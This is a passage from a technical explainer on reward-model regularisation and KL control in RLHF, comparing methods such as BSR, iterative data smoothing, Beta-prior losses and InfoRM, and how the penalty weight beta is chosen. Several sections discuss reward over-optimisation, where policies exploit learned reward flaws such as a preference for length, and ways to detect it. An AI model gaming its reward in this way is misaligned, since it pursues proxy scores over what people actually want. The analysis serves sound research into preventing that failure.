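so it also discourages differences in level between pairs. With 128 pairs per batch and $\eta=0.001$, the setting in the four tests, the weight on that variance is only 0.000008. The margin doesn't appear in the expression at all.

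It is therefore surprising that such a weak penalty shrinks the hidden states, but a mismatch in the paper may explain it. Hong and colleagues' printed gradient is proportional to each response's own score, whereas the derivative of their printed loss is proportional to the batch average. The printed gradient matches a different penalty, the mean of the squared scores, which does bound the margin. For a single unanimous pair, the optimal margin $m$ under that penalty satisfies $m(1+e^m)=2/\eta$, giving 5.8 for $\eta=0.001$ and 3.9 for $\eta=0.01$. If the experiments used that penalty, BSR is close to a Gaussian prior on the scores. If they used the loss as printed, any limit on the margins came from training and not from the optimum.

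### Harder pairs and shorter answers

Hong and colleagues then applied BSR to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and evaluated it on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. In the hard pairs, the two responses differ only subtly.

| Weight $\eta$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
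| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The claimed improvement of more than 5% on complex tasks corresponds to the hard column, where the strongest penalty gained 7.9 points. The same model lost 6.5 points on easy pairs, so overall accuracy barely changed. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because the ordinary model did worse than guessing on hard pairs, and RM-Bench reports that accuracy on hard pairs is the best predictor of a trained policy's performance, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it.

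Another team trained and released the model in the first row, so its training may differ in more than the penalty. It is safer to compare the three BSR rows with each other, and they also show worse results on easy pairs and better results on hard ones.

The effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of directions across which they spread, rose from 23.3 on training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench for the ordinary model, but barely changed for the BSR model (33.5 and 33.6). Hong and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the ordinary model had compressed its training data too tightly and couldn't represent new text in the same way.

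They also trained policies against both kinds of reward model with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. In the experiment with the gold model, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for five epochs. Its gold score levelled off in the second half of training under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under BSR. This plateau is a milder failure than the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

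The policy trained against the eight-billion-parameter models had no gold standard, so GPT-4 judged its answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an adjustment for length.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with BSR | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The reported 40% cut in answer length is relative to the starting policy. Compared with the policy trained with the ordinary model, the cut is 39%. The reported 7% gain in win rate is a relative change from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.61 percentage points. The drop in length is much larger than the gain in win rate, and it suggests that the BSR model gave less reward for length alone.

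### Rarely compared responses

BSR treats a pair judged once and a pair judged a thousand times alike. Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing to treat them differently. After each epoch, the algorithm moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,y + \gamma\,\sigma(m).$$

With $\gamma=0.7$, the value used in the language-model experiments, a label of 1 on a pair with a predicted probability of 0.6 becomes 0.72. The next epoch trains on this softened label. This resembles label smoothing, except that the amount of smoothing depends on what the model has learned from the rest of the data.

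Their analysis of a single gradient step explains why stopping early already helps. If all options start with equal scores, one step gives each option a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their three-option example, option 1 beats option 2 about 731 times in 1,000, and option 3 wins its only comparison, which is against option 1. Wins minus losses is then about 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3, so option 1 ranks first after one step, whereas full training would favour option 3.

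For longer training, the paper models the scores and labels with a pair of differential equations and proves that their only resting point is a margin of zero. Useful margins would then be temporary, and the method would depend on stopping training before they disappear. But the equations don't quite match the algorithm, because they move the labels of votes for B towards $1-\sigma(m)$, whereas the algorithm moves every label towards $\sigma(m)$.

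The calculation comes out better for the algorithm itself. Suppose $k$ of $n$ people prefer A, and let $\bar y$ be the average label, which starts at $k/n$. With a step size $\alpha$ for the margin,

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \alpha n\,(\bar y-\sigma(m)), \qquad \frac{d\bar y}{dt} = \gamma\,(\sigma(m)-\bar y).$$

The two rates are always in the ratio $-\alpha n/\gamma$, so $m+(\alpha n/\gamma)\bar y$ never changes. Starting from a margin of zero, training comes to rest where

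$$\frac{k}{n}-\sigma(m) = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha n}\,m.$$

This is the optimum under weight decay with strength $\gamma/(\alpha n)$, which falls as the pair collects votes. For a unanimous pair, the final margin is 0.40, 1.63 and 5.25 when $\alpha n/\gamma$ is 1, 10 and 1,000 respectively. For a 70–30 pair with $\alpha n/\gamma=1{,}000$, it is 0.84, close to the correct 0.85. Iterative data smoothing therefore gives a finite margin without a KL term and, unlike the Beta-prior loss, increases that margin as agreeing votes accumulate.

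Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on small problems with 10 or 20 options and 60 comparisons, using only one random seed. Training with the ordinary loss led to overfitting, while with smoothing the test loss fell and then levelled off. They then trained reward models with 125 million to three billion parameters on labels from a six-billion-parameter gold model. The ordinary models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the smoothed ones kept improving.

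For policy training, each method used the reward-model checkpoint with its lowest evaluation loss, so the ordinary reward model came from before overfitting made it worse. A policy trained against it still over-optimised within a few thousand steps, while the gold reward kept growing for the policy trained against the smoothed model. Choosing a checkpoint this way limits reward-model overfitting, but in this experiment it didn't prevent reward over-optimisation.

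### An ablation of the KL term

In their 2026 paper on Beta priors, Hong and colleagues tested the KL term directly by training four reward models from the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. All four used the same preference data and the same format for the examples in the prompt. One used the Bradley-Terry loss. The other three used the new loss, one with no KL term, one with a fixed KL weight of 0.1, and one with a KL weight that falls as the number of examples $N$ rises.

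The test measures how well a model follows a mixture of preferences. The researchers took examples from a safety dataset and reversed the labels on a fraction $r$ of them, varying $r$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on other pairs. Ideally this rate would equal $r$, and the calibration error is the average gap between the two.

| Loss | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
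|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| New loss, no KL | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New loss, fixed KL | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| New loss, weighted KL | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A model that ignored its examples and followed the reversed preference on half the pairs would have an error of 0.27, and the two versions without a KL term did about as well as that. A model that always followed the majority of its examples would have an error of 0.18, and both KL versions did better than that when they had 16 or more examples.

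The new loss without KL was no better than Bradley-Terry, so the Beta distribution alone doesn't explain the improvement. The KL term also improved the trade-off between answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. With 32 examples, the area under the trade-off curve on RM-Bench was 0.93 for Bradley-Terry, 0.91 for the new loss without KL, 0.98 with a fixed KL weight and 0.99 with the falling weight.

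"Calibration" usually means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This test records only which response ranks higher, so it doesn't measure calibration in that sense. Multiplying every margin by ten would leave the error unchanged. The theorem behind the loss is about the size of margins, so it can't by itself explain a change in rankings.

The KL term may help indirectly by keeping margins small enough for the examples in the prompt to matter. If training has produced a margin of 10 from the text of two responses alone, the examples must shift it by more than 10 to reverse the choice. At a margin of 2.4, a shift of just over 2.4 is enough. This explanation is plausible, but the ablation can't confirm it because it doesn't report margins.

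The comparison between fixed and falling weights complicates the explanation, because the tightest limit on the margin was not consistently the best. A fixed weight of 0.1 puts the best margin at 2.40 for every $N$. If the falling weight also starts at 0.1, as in the model that Hong and colleagues chose for their main experiments, the best margin rises to 5.08 at 16 examples. The falling weight did slightly better with 16 examples and clearly better with 32, but the fixed weight did better with four.

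A sweep over $\lambda$ agrees with the theorem more directly. Hong and colleagues trained models with $\lambda$ equal to 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Later in training, smaller values gave a higher predicted preference $\mu$ and a higher concentration $\tau$, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Averaged equally over the five example counts used in training, the best $\mu$ for these values of $\lambda$ would be 0.97, 0.88 and 0.82. But these models trained for a single epoch of 512 updates, which already limits margins, so the sweep provides little evidence about what the KL term would do in a long run.

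### Accuracy and policy training with the Beta-prior model

The new model made better use of examples than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model but was not much more accurate. On RM-Bench, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one labelled pair from the relevant domain to 70.8% with 64. The ordinary model, which was twice the size, scored 70.2% with no examples. Adding examples to its prompt didn't help, and with 64 of them its accuracy fell to 67.8%.

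Hong and colleagues also used the model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. They compared the model with an ordinary reward model and with a program that checks the final answer exactly. MATH500 is a test of 500 problems.

| Source of reward | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 37.2% |
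| Exact checker | 50.4% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 51.4% |
| Beta-prior model, $\lambda=0.5$ | 50.2% |
| Beta-prior model, $\lambda=0.1$ | 53.8% |

The best result beats the Bradley-Terry model by 12 of 500 problems, or 2.4 points. This is weak evidence, because with accuracy near 50% the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points. The gap between the two values of $\lambda$ is larger, at 18 problems, and the stronger KL term did worse. The Bradley-Terry reward model was also from a different family, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, while the Beta-prior model came from the same Qwen3 family as the policy.

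This experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit from smaller margins. The policy had no KL penalty ($\beta=0$), so multiplying every reward by a positive constant wouldn't change which policy is best. The training method, GRPO, also normally divides rewards by their spread among responses to the same prompt, which cancels their scale. Any advantage therefore had to come from how the reward model ranked the responses and from the relative spacing of their rewards.

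Hong and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the exact checker only on responses from the policy before training. The correlation was 0.691 for $\lambda=0.1$, 0.685 for $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.663 for the Bradley-Terry model, so the first two rewards were slightly better at the start. This comparison doesn't test for over-optimisation, in which the learned reward and the true accuracy diverge as the policy changes. The checker could have provided that test, since it can grade every response during training.

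### Evidence from other regularised reward models

Miao and colleagues ran a similar test of InfoRM, which places its KL term on the reward model's latent representation. They trained reward models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on rankings from a seven-billion-parameter gold model, both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels reversed. In the noisy version, a label agrees with the gold ranking 75% of the time. The best margin for predicting a fresh label is therefore $\log 3$, or about 1.10, on every pair, and any larger margin is overconfident.

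When policies were trained against the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the learned score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with and without noise. In further experiments on human preference data, GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers to requests for help. InfoRM's policy won 54.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 12.0%, with the rest tied. Against a KL-penalised policy, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%.

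InfoRM's results are stronger evidence about policies than the Beta-prior paper's, but they support a different KL term. InfoRM adds a new encoder, random sampling and a KL penalty all at once, so these comparisons don't show that the KL penalty alone caused the gain. A finite margin and the removal of irrelevant details from the representation may each have contributed.

Miao and colleagues also used the latent representation to derive a warning signal for over-optimisation. They grouped a policy's responses into clusters in the latent space and measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting policy. In one run with the ordinary reward model, the total distance, weighted by cluster size, jumped between 600 and 700 training steps, as unusual responses appeared, most of which GPT-4 judged to be over-optimised. The total stayed much lower when the policy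 trained with InfoRM.

According to Hong and colleagues, the earlier paper *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and others, 2024) uses uncertainty estimates to reduce over-optimisation when a system picks the highest-scoring of several responses. The related method they describe, Laplace-LoRA, estimates uncertainty about a small set of fine-tuned weights. A Beta output instead expresses uncertainty about one preference, so evidence for one approach doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

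Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. They update part of the reward model during policy training and feed it the policy's own hidden states. They found that reward models often give almost identical scores to a group of responses late in training, so they add a term that rewards larger relative gaps. This term standardises the scores first, so it changes their spacing without rewarding a larger overall scale. The loss also has a Bradley-Terry part, which treats the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the winner and loser, and this part still pushes the scale up.

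Huang and colleagues report gains of 2.9 to 6.1 points over ordinary RLOO in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The result shows that a reward model trained without a KL term in its own loss can improve a policy, and that scores can be too close together to guide training, as well as too far apart. It doesn't show that wide gaps between scores are good, because the hidden-state input and the continual updates may account for much of the gain.

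## How does KL control in reinforcement learning address the same problem?

Without a penalty, policy training also has an optimum at infinity, because the policy with the highest expected reward always gives its top-scoring response. KL control moves the optimum to a policy that keeps some probability on every response the reference policy could give. How much it keeps depends on the reward margin divided by $\beta$, so the penalty can't preserve that probability if reward-model training has let the margins grow without bound.

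### Why reward alone favours a single response

For one prompt, the expected reward is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, which is linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose response A scores $m$ higher than response B. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises the expected reward by $0.01m$, whether the policy currently produces A 50% or 98% of the time. The gain never shrinks, so the best policy puts no probability on B.

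In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from two more familiar problems, poor exploration and a flawed reward, because a policy would still collapse if it explored every possible response or if its reward captured human preferences perfectly. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation or summarisation, where a single best answer might seem enough, because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and because a model's single most probable output is often poor. They cite studies of translation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

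The resemblance to the runaway margin is close. A language model computes its probabilities from unbounded numbers called logits. With two responses, let $\theta$ be the log odds of A over B, so that $\pi(A) = \sigma(\theta)$. The expected reward is then $r_B + m\,\sigma(\theta)$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is

$$m\,\sigma(\theta)\big(1-\sigma(\theta)\big).$$

This is positive at every finite $\theta$ and shrinks like $e^{-\theta}$, just as the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss shrinks like $e^{-m}$. Training therefore approaches the boundary slowly. With a margin of 2.40 and equal starting probabilities, B still has a probability of about 0.04% after plain gradient ascent for a training time of 1,000. More training would reduce it further.

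### The penalised optimum

KL control subtracts $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the expected reward. For one prompt the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

The best policy comes from the same merging step that gave the optimum for the Beta prior. Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and moving it inside the logarithm gives

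$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values add up to $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z$ makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

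$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It weights the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ this weight is $e^{r}$, which is the response's Bradley-Terry strength.

The optimum is interior because the slope of the KL is infinite where a probability reaches zero. Suppose responses A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, A's reward is higher by 10, and $\beta=1$. If a policy that always gives A moves one millionth of its probability to B, its expected reward falls by 0.00001, but the penalty falls by about 0.000015, so the objective improves. In general, giving a probability $\varepsilon$ to an abandoned response reduces expected reward in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and reduces the penalty by roughly $\beta\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is larger for small enough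 $\varepsilon$ whatever the margin. The exception is a response with zero probability under the reference policy, which stays at zero because the KL is infinite for any policy that uses it.

The steepness comes from only one half of the KL. Splitting up the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The last sum is linear in $\pi$, just like the expected reward, so a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely would still leave the optimum at the boundary. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, compared the two versions. When they only added the reference model's log probability to the reward, the best policy was deterministic, and they had to reintroduce randomness after training. With the full KL, the entropy term made the best policy random by itself.

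Although the slope of the KL is infinite at the boundary, its value there is finite. With two equally likely responses, the penalty for complete collapse is only $\beta\log 2$. The optimum beats collapse by

$$\beta\log\big(1+e^{-m/\beta}\big),$$

which is $\beta$ times the ordinary preference loss at a margin of $m/\beta$. At $\beta=1$, this is 0.087 for a margin of 2.40 and 0.000045 for a margin of 10. The confidence penalty on a reward model has the same weakness, and for the same reason, since its KL also has the trained distribution first and is also bounded in a two-way choice. At large margins an optimum exists, but training has almost nothing to gain by stopping there.

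### The two KL terms compared

KL control and the Beta-prior loss are instances of one problem. Let $q$ be the distribution to choose, $p$ a fixed anchor, $\ell$ a loss and $w$ a weight. Then

$$\min_q\; \mathbb{E}_q[\ell] + w\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \qquad\text{has the solution}\qquad q^* \propto p\,e^{-\ell/w}.$$

In the reward model, the loss for a preference probability $z$ is $-\log z$ and the weight is $\lambda(N)$, so the exponential is $z^{1/\lambda(N)}$. When $\lambda(N)=0.1$, this is $z^{10}$, which with a uniform prior gives the Beta(11, 1) found earlier. In the policy, the loss is $-r(y)$ and the weight is $\beta$, so the exponential is $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

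| | KL term in the Beta-prior loss | KL control of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution being trained | The preference probability for one pair | All responses to one prompt |
| Anchor | A prior, usually uniform | A trained language model |
| What moves it off the anchor | An annotator's choice | The reward model's scores |
| Optimum | Prior $\times\; z^{1/\lambda(N)}$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times e^{r/\beta}$ |
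| Where it applies | Pairs in the training data | Responses the policy produces |
| Error it can limit | Overconfidence about a label | Moving too far on the strength of a score |

KL regularisation makes a reward model less certain by pulling it towards a uniform prior, which favours neither response. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference policy that contains most of what the language model has learned about writing. This keeps the text fluent and on topic, qualities the reward model may never have learned to score.

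The factor $z^{1/\lambda(N)}$ can't exceed 1, and the developer sets its exponent, whereas $e^{r/\beta}$ contains a learned score $r$, which has no upper limit unless reward-model training imposes one.

KL control can limit the effect of errors that the KL term in the reward model's loss can't, because it applies to whatever the policy writes. In the earlier example, a reward model that had learned only to prefer longer answers gave one with 1,000 extra words a margin of 24, despite the KL term in its loss. If the reference policy is a million times less likely to produce the long answer than the short one, the best policy at $\beta=1$ still favours the long answer by about 26,000 to 1, but at $\beta=2$ it favours the short one by about 6 to 1.

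However, neither term corrects a wrong ranking. In Zhu and colleagues' three-option problem, one unlucky label puts a worthless option ahead of the best one. If the ordinary loss makes that lead infinite, the optimal policy always gives the worthless option, for any finite $\beta$. If a KL term with $\lambda(N)=0.1$ limits the lead to 2.40, the optimal policy depends on $\beta$. With a reference policy that splits evenly between the three options, the optimal policy gives the truly best option 8% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 31% at $\beta=10$. The reference policy gives it 33% of the time, so a stronger penalty reduces the harm but does not improve on the reference policy.

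### The reading as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues argue that KL control is a form of Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Because $J(\pi)$ equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ plus a constant, training the policy means searching for the policy closest to that posterior, which statisticians call variational inference.

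This view separates choosing a target from reaching it. A developer can specify the wrong $\pi^*$, or specify a good one and fail to reach it. An inflated margin is an error in the target, so a better optimiser makes the result worse. A developer can also pursue the same target without training the policy, for example by sampling text from the reference model and discarding unacceptable samples.

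Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while methods that minimise a KL divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as KL control. They infer that KL control succeeds because of the divergence, not the reward maximisation. The first claim is mathematically convincing. The second shows that reinforcement learning isn't necessary, but it is weaker evidence about which part of KL control makes it succeed, since the other methods also need a target that encodes what people want.

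They admit that their account gives little help with choosing $\beta$. They also mention an unexplained finding from Bai and colleagues (2022), that expected reward during training is roughly linear in the square root of the KL from the starting policy. The closed form goes some way towards explaining it. If scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises the mean by $s^2/\beta$, at a KL of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

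$$\text{gain in reward} = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

This describes the best policies for different values of $\beta$, but Bai and colleagues measured successive stages of training, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

### Why only the ratio of reward to β matters

The scores enter the optimum only through $r/\beta$. For two responses,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{m/\beta}.$$

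If the reference policy gives both equally often, $\pi^*(A) = \sigma(m/\beta)$.

| Margin | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 0.992 | 0.917 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 | 0.881 |

At $\beta=1$, the policy's probability of giving A equals the reward model's probability that annotators prefer A. A margin of 2.40, the optimum for a uniform Beta prior with $\lambda(N)=0.1$, therefore leads to a policy that gives B one time in twelve. With a margin of 10, the policy gives B about once in 22,000 responses. To get the first policy from the reward model with a margin of 10, a developer would have to raise $\beta$ to about 4.2.

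A fixed KL penalty cannot offset a reward margin that grows without limit. Under the ordinary loss, the margin for a unanimous pair is close to $\log t$ after the reward model has trained for time $t$, so the policy's odds for A are close to $t^{1/\beta}$. Training the reward model ten times as long multiplies the odds by about ten at $\beta=1$ and by about ten billion at $\beta=0.1$. The policy's optimum is interior for any particular reward model, but it moves towards the boundary as the reward model trains.

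KL control needs a bounded reward scale. If all the scores for a prompt lie within a range $R$, the best policy can change the probability of any response from its reference value by a factor of at most $e^{R/\beta}$ in either direction. With scores between −1 and 1, this factor is 7.4 at $\beta=1$ but about $2\times10^{17}$ at $\beta=0.05$, so bounding the scores keeps the policy close to the reference only if $\beta$ is large enough relative to $R$.

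Instead of fixing $\beta$, a developer can choose a target KL and adjust $\beta$ until the policy meets it. In the two-response case, a KL of 0.368 corresponds to giving A 90% of the time. Producing this policy requires $\beta\approx1.09$ for a margin of 2.40 and $\beta\approx4.55$ for a margin of 10. A KL target therefore removes the effect of inflating every margin by the same factor, but not the effect of inflating some margins more than others, because uneven inflation changes which responses account for the KL.

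### The cost of small margins

Small margins can also slow the policy's improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates the speed of improvement to the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the responses that the current policy produces. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses, so it is low when the reward model barely separates the policy's likely responses.

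Razin and colleagues prove that if $V$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$. The bound holds for both the true reward and the learned one. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. They show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training. The proof assumes bounded scores, exact gradients and very small steps, but they found the same pattern in experiments on models of up to eight billion parameters, using the sampled gradients that developers use.

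With two equally likely responses, the variance is $m^2/4$, which is 1.44 for a margin of 2.40 and 25 for a margin of 10. The theorem's bound on training time is 2.6 times as large for the smaller margin. Direct calculation gives a larger gap. Without a penalty, gradient ascent needs a training time of 5.5 to raise $\pi(A)$ from 50% to 90% at a margin of 2.40, and 1.3 at a margin of 10.

Rescaling the scores removes most of this disadvantage. Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, and multiplying $\beta$ by $c$ as well leaves the best policy unchanged. Razin and colleagues normalise the scores in their own experiments so that variance measures separation rather than scale. Adam's adaptive step sizes would also cancel much of the difference.

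Rescaling can't undo uneven compression, though. With a Beta prior and $\lambda(N)=0.1$, a good response's margin over a baseline shrinks from 2.20 to 1.61, and an excellent response's margin shrinks from 4.60 to 2.29. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 1.37 to restore the first margin to 2.20, the second is still only 3.13, so the gap between the two responses shrinks from 2.40 to 0.93. Late in training, a policy produces mostly good responses, and differences among them account for most of the remaining variance. A strong KL term in the reward model may therefore slow the final improvements more than the early ones.

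Razin and colleagues also show that training can be slow even when the reward model is accurate. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model that increases the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and a highly inaccurate one that increases it much faster. In their experiments, training on a learned reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the learned reward had higher variance. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one language model can work badly for another.

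These results mean that a developer can't judge a KL-regularised reward model by its calibration or accuracy alone. They don't justify letting margins grow without limit, because high variance speeds up movement towards whatever the reward model prefers, including its mistakes.

### From melodies to summaries

KL control comes from stochastic optimal control, the study of how to steer systems that are partly random. Jaques and colleagues applied it to text-like sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, kept a fixed copy as the reference, and trained another copy on rewards for following rules of music theory. Their objective divides the reward by a constant $c$ and subtracts the KL, so $c$ has the role of $\beta$. Listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing than those of the original network. The same method, applied to strings that describe molecules,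 produced a higher proportion of valid molecules.

They said explicitly that they did not completely trust either the data or the reward. The network trained on data alone produced melodies that wandered from idea to idea, and the hand-written rules captured only part of what makes a melody good.

Jaques then led a dialogue project, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), which based rewards on signs of people's reactions in recorded conversations. People rated the models with KL control significantly higher than the baselines without it. The models' language remained plausible but became more polite and cheerful, presumably because people had responded well to that tone.

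Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined KL control with a reward model learned from human comparisons. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and trained it on the modified reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives several reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's entropy up and keeps its text within the range where the reward model is valid. In the paper's writing-style tasks, it also defined part of the goal, because annotators judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and coherence depended on staying close to the reference model. With 5,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment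 and 86% for vivid description.

Ziegler and colleagues also normalised the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's samples. If training had doubled every margin, normalisation would have halved them again, so a given $\beta$ has roughly the same effect with different reward models. Normalisation doesn't cap individual scores, so responses unlike the reference policy's samples can still score far outside the usual range.

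In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only on examples. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.05. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which fixes the scores' level but not their scale.

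A coefficient of 0.05 is small for scores on that scale. When Stiennon and colleagues filtered their data by length, the summaries they removed scored more than 0.5 below the others on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that people prefer the better summary about 62% of the time. But $0.5/0.05$ is 10, so if the reference policy produced both summaries equally often, the best policy would favour the better one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, to 1. At this coefficient, the KL penalty restrains the policy mainly because most alternatives are not equally likely under the reference policy. Over a few dozen words, one text can easily be $e^{10}$ times less probable than another.

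Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of KL coefficients and found that summaries improved under light optimisation but got worse when the policy moved too far from the reference policy.

### Computing the penalty and choosing β

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for ordinary text, because $Z$ sums over every possible response. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used continuations of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about $10^{113}$ sequences. For a known reward and modest KL values, they estimated $\pi^*$ by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After training on two million continuations, the policies received clearly less reward than this estimate at the same KL, although longer training closed most of the gap. A practical policy may therefore stay near its reference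 partly because training ended before it reached the optimum.

Developers don't compute the KL exactly during training either. As Lambert describes, they sample a response from the policy, compute its log probability under both models and take the difference. Because a language model writes one token at a time, the difference is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})},$$

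where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. This lets training charge the penalty to individual tokens. The reward model, by contrast, scores only the finished response.

The estimate for a single response can be negative even though the KL can't. If the policy gives A 90% of the time and the reference gives it 50% of the time, a sample of A contributes $\log 1.8 = 0.59$ and a sample of B contributes $\log 0.2 = -1.61$. Their average under the policy is the true KL of 0.368.

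Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values. In some experiments they therefore chose a target $K^*$ for the KL and adjusted $\beta$ to reach it. If $K_t$ is the KL after update $t$, the rule is

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \frac{K_t}{K^*} - 1,$$

with $e_t$ kept between −0.2 and 0.2.

If the KL is above the target, $\beta$ rises by at most 2% per update. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for sentiment (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Over 24 tokens, 10 nats is 0.42 per token, so the policy typically gave its chosen token about 1.5 times the probability that the reference model did. The summarisation experiments instead used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

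According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed $\beta$, and many recipes for training reasoning models on automatically checked answers omit the KL term. In the lecture slides, Lambert notes that the widely used training library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller, and that another codebase, open-instruct, applies a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 directly in the loss.

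Without a KL term, the best policy for a given reward is again at the boundary, and only the limits of training keep the policy away from it. Those limits may be stronger than they sound. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which many policies could solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tended to find ones close in KL to the starting model. But relying on this tendency gives a developer no control over where the policy ends up, as with stopping reward-model training after one epoch. An automatic checker at least has a fixed scale, usually 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, whereas a learned reward's scale depends on how its margins grew.

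## Does the KL term inside direct preference optimisation keep margins finite?

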